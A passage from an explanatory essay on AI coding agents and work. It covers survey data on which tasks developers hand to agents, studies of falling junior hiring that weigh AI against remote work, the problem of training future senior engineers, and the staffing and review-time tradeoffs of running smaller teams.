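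Nine of the 13 developers worked on familiar tasks and reviewed every change the agent made. Another three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not always read the code, relying more on watching the agent's decisions and trying out the program. Developers may therefore check code less closely when the task is unfamiliar to them.

In the survey, developers described tasks that they considered suitable or unsuitable for agents. The table shows how many people mentioned each kind:

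| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Deployment systems | 3 | 8 |
| Business rules or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

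Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people they contacted replied. The respondents probably liked agents more than most developers do, yet none said that an agent could replace human decision-making. But people may overestimate how much their own judgement adds, and the study did not test whether leaving these decisions to people led to better software.

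Developers complained that agents struggled with complex logic and older code, but better models could remove those objections. Responsibility is a more durable reason to keep people involved. One respondent reviewed the agent's work independently because they were responsible for everything they delivered, which would still be true if the agent made fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions and Ferris and Bonilla's study of a healthcare operator later found a similar division of work. For difficult decisions, the operator asked models from several companies for independent recommendations and then considered their reasons. She could choose which decisions to make herself because she ran the project, but an employee may have to accept the division an employer sets.

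### Employment of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is replacing workers concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work language models could do. It found no widespread job loss, but a gap among workers aged 22 to 25.

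Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. If it had also grown 10% in the exposed occupations, there would have been 110 young workers in them for every 100 at the start. There were 89, which is 19% fewer. This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Companies mainly hired fewer of them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

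The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them. Occupations where people used it more to support their own work showed no similar pattern. This fits the contrast between replacement and empowerment, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues claim only a correlation.

They also give reasons for caution. In one comparison, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved that gap to nine points. The adjustment could remove the effect of some other shock to graduate jobs, or it could remove part of AI's real effect, since AI may be best at reproducing what people learn in formal education. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT was released. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll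 sample but only 2.2 points in a national survey, and the true survey gap could plausibly be zero.

### The remote-work explanation

Remote work may explain much of the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the link with remote work remained, while the link with AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

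According to the Irish Times (2026), junior staff need more supervision and learn by working beside experienced colleagues, which is harder from home. The timing also supports this explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative fall in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

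Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their payroll data. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduced the 18-point gap only to 15 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. The effects of remote work and AI may also be connected, since companies that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

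### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a US household survey to check whether unemployment had risen among graduates aged 22 to 25. It compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group normally rises when students graduate. It found no spike, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one did not change the result.

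This finding is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed, though not as a programmer. A gradual decline since 2022 might also not appear as a sudden rise in unemployment in 2026. But Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against the stronger claim that AI has already left large numbers of new graduates without work.

These studies don't show what happens when a particular software team adopts agents. Exposure is measured by occupation, so programmers at two companies can be rated equally exposed even if only one company uses agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out computer occupations, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on software jobs and is weak evidence about them. The studies also don't measure whether the remaining staff could still oversee their systems. Finding out would require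 following teams that adopted agents at different times and recording their hiring, review time and incidents.

### Where future seniors come from

A company that stops hiring juniors, for whatever reason, may later lack seniors who can oversee its agents. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* quotes Brynjolfsson's worry about a labour market "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers".

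Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. A new graduate may know how to write a database query, but would usually have to work on the system to learn that two customers can share a company name and that this once sent orders to the wrong person. In the payroll data, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, though this is only suggestive evidence that AI makes tacit knowledge more valuable.

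Expertise appears to matter most when an agent's work goes wrong. In Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found that users rated as experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Claude inferred both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the ratings may not be independent.

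The effects of a hiring freeze can take years to appear. Suppose a company has 20 seniors, two of whom leave each year, and it takes five years to train a replacement. If half of the juniors leave during training, the company must hire four a year. A three-year freeze would save money immediately. The number of seniors would stay at 20 for the first five years, then fall to 14 over the next three because nobody would be ready for promotion.

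The company could hire seniors from elsewhere, but that works only if other companies have trained them. Each company has a reason to leave training to its competitors, because a junior it trains may take a better-paid job with one of them. If many companies leave training to others, they will compete for a shrinking group of experienced people.

Agents may improve enough that companies need fewer senior engineers. People from other professions may also do some of the oversight, since Anthropic found that knowing the task mattered more than having a software job. But a company that relies on either possibility and is wrong would need at least five years to train replacements.

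The remedy depends partly on the cause. If remote work is the main problem, employers could redesign hybrid work around training, mentoring and collaboration, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests. If agents have taken over the tasks that juniors used to do, managers would have to reserve some of those tasks for them. In either case, seniors need time to teach. A senior who spent three hours a week with each of two juniors would use 15% of a 40-hour week.

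### Targets, job cuts and time for review

Output targets can lead reviewers to just sign off on changes. If a company counts merged pull requests, as the one with the doubling target did, a reviewer who refuses a bad change lowers the count. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan that companies can easily measure an increase in output but not its later effects. A company could instead count only changes that nobody has had to undo or repair within, say, 60 days. Developers would then have a reason to refuse bad changes, though some faults would still appear too late to count.

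Job cuts can leave fewer people to deal with the consequences of faster output. Amazon employees claimed that incidents increased after job cuts, the Financial Times reported. Employees can see whether their workload has grown, but the timing doesn't show that the cuts caused the increase in incidents, because Amazon was also expanding its use of AI tools. The two could also reinforce each other if agents produce more changes while fewer people know the systems well enough to judge those changes.

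Companies can also lose money by replacing experienced staff with cheaper staff who use agents. An engineer at a London software company told Nolan that much of what less technical colleagues built with AI was poor and often broke. Senior engineers then had to repair it, which offset the savings. This is one person's account, but it shows why companies should count repair time when estimating what agents save.

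Staffing plans need to include protected review time. On the invented team, the two seniors each spend four hours a week on review. If the company cut one senior job and kept the same rules, the remaining senior would have eight hours of review a week, even if output stayed the same. Managers could instead reserve the review hours first, then limit how many changes agents may submit to what fits in those hours. Without such a limit, review time is the easiest thing to cut when a deadline approaches.

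### Workers' part in the decisions

The EU requires employers to inform workers about high-risk AI systems, but this duty does not give workers a vote on which tasks an agent takes over. A company could go further by adapting Shao and colleagues' method. Developers would rate how much human involvement each of their tasks needs and, separately, how much they want to keep the task. People who know the agent well would rate what it can do. The team could then discuss the tasks where the answers differ most.

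Developers' preferences are useful evidence, but they don't measure safety. In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers were less willing to automate tasks that they enjoyed or that made them worry about losing their jobs. A developer might want to keep an enjoyable design task that an agent does well and give up tedious security checks that need a person. Developers may also hide what an agent can do if they expect the company to use their answers to cut jobs. They would be more likely to answer honestly if the company promised not to base job cuts on the ratings.

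Developers know how many changes they can review properly, so there is a good case for letting them set that limit and pause the agents when the review queue is full. The company still has to set the budget, and someone responsible for customers' data should decide how much risk is acceptable, because customers would bear much of the harm and aren't present to object.

### The case for a smaller team

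Employers have a serious argument for employing fewer people. If six developers with agents can do the work of eight, keeping the other two raises costs, and competitors may offer the same product for less. Removing reviewers who approve nearly everything may sacrifice little protection. A small group who know the system well might oversee agents better than a large group who approve changes without reading them. Employers can also reduce staff gradually by not replacing people who leave.

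At $100 an hour, two jobs cost the invented company $400,000 a year. If cutting them led to one extra $500,000 incident every two years, the expected loss would be $250,000 a year and the company would still save $150,000. With one extra incident every year, it would lose $100,000. Whether the cut saves money therefore depends on how many more incidents the smaller team would have, which the company probably doesn't know when it cuts the jobs.

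The calculation also leaves out problems that appear later. With six people sharing on-call duty, each would be on call for almost nine weeks a year instead of six and a half. Fewer people would know each part of the system, and the company would have fewer juniors to promote. The savings may also be smaller than expected. Nolan cites a September 2025 report in which the consulting firm Bain & Company found only modest savings from AI in programming, though agents have improved since then.

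A company can test a smaller team before it eliminates any jobs. It could move two developers to other work for six months, keep them available to return, and record incidents, repair time and review time. Serious incidents may be too rare to show a difference in six months, but an overloaded review queue would probably appear within weeks. The company could then bring back the two developers, who know the system, whereas it couldn't count on rehiring them after a layoff.
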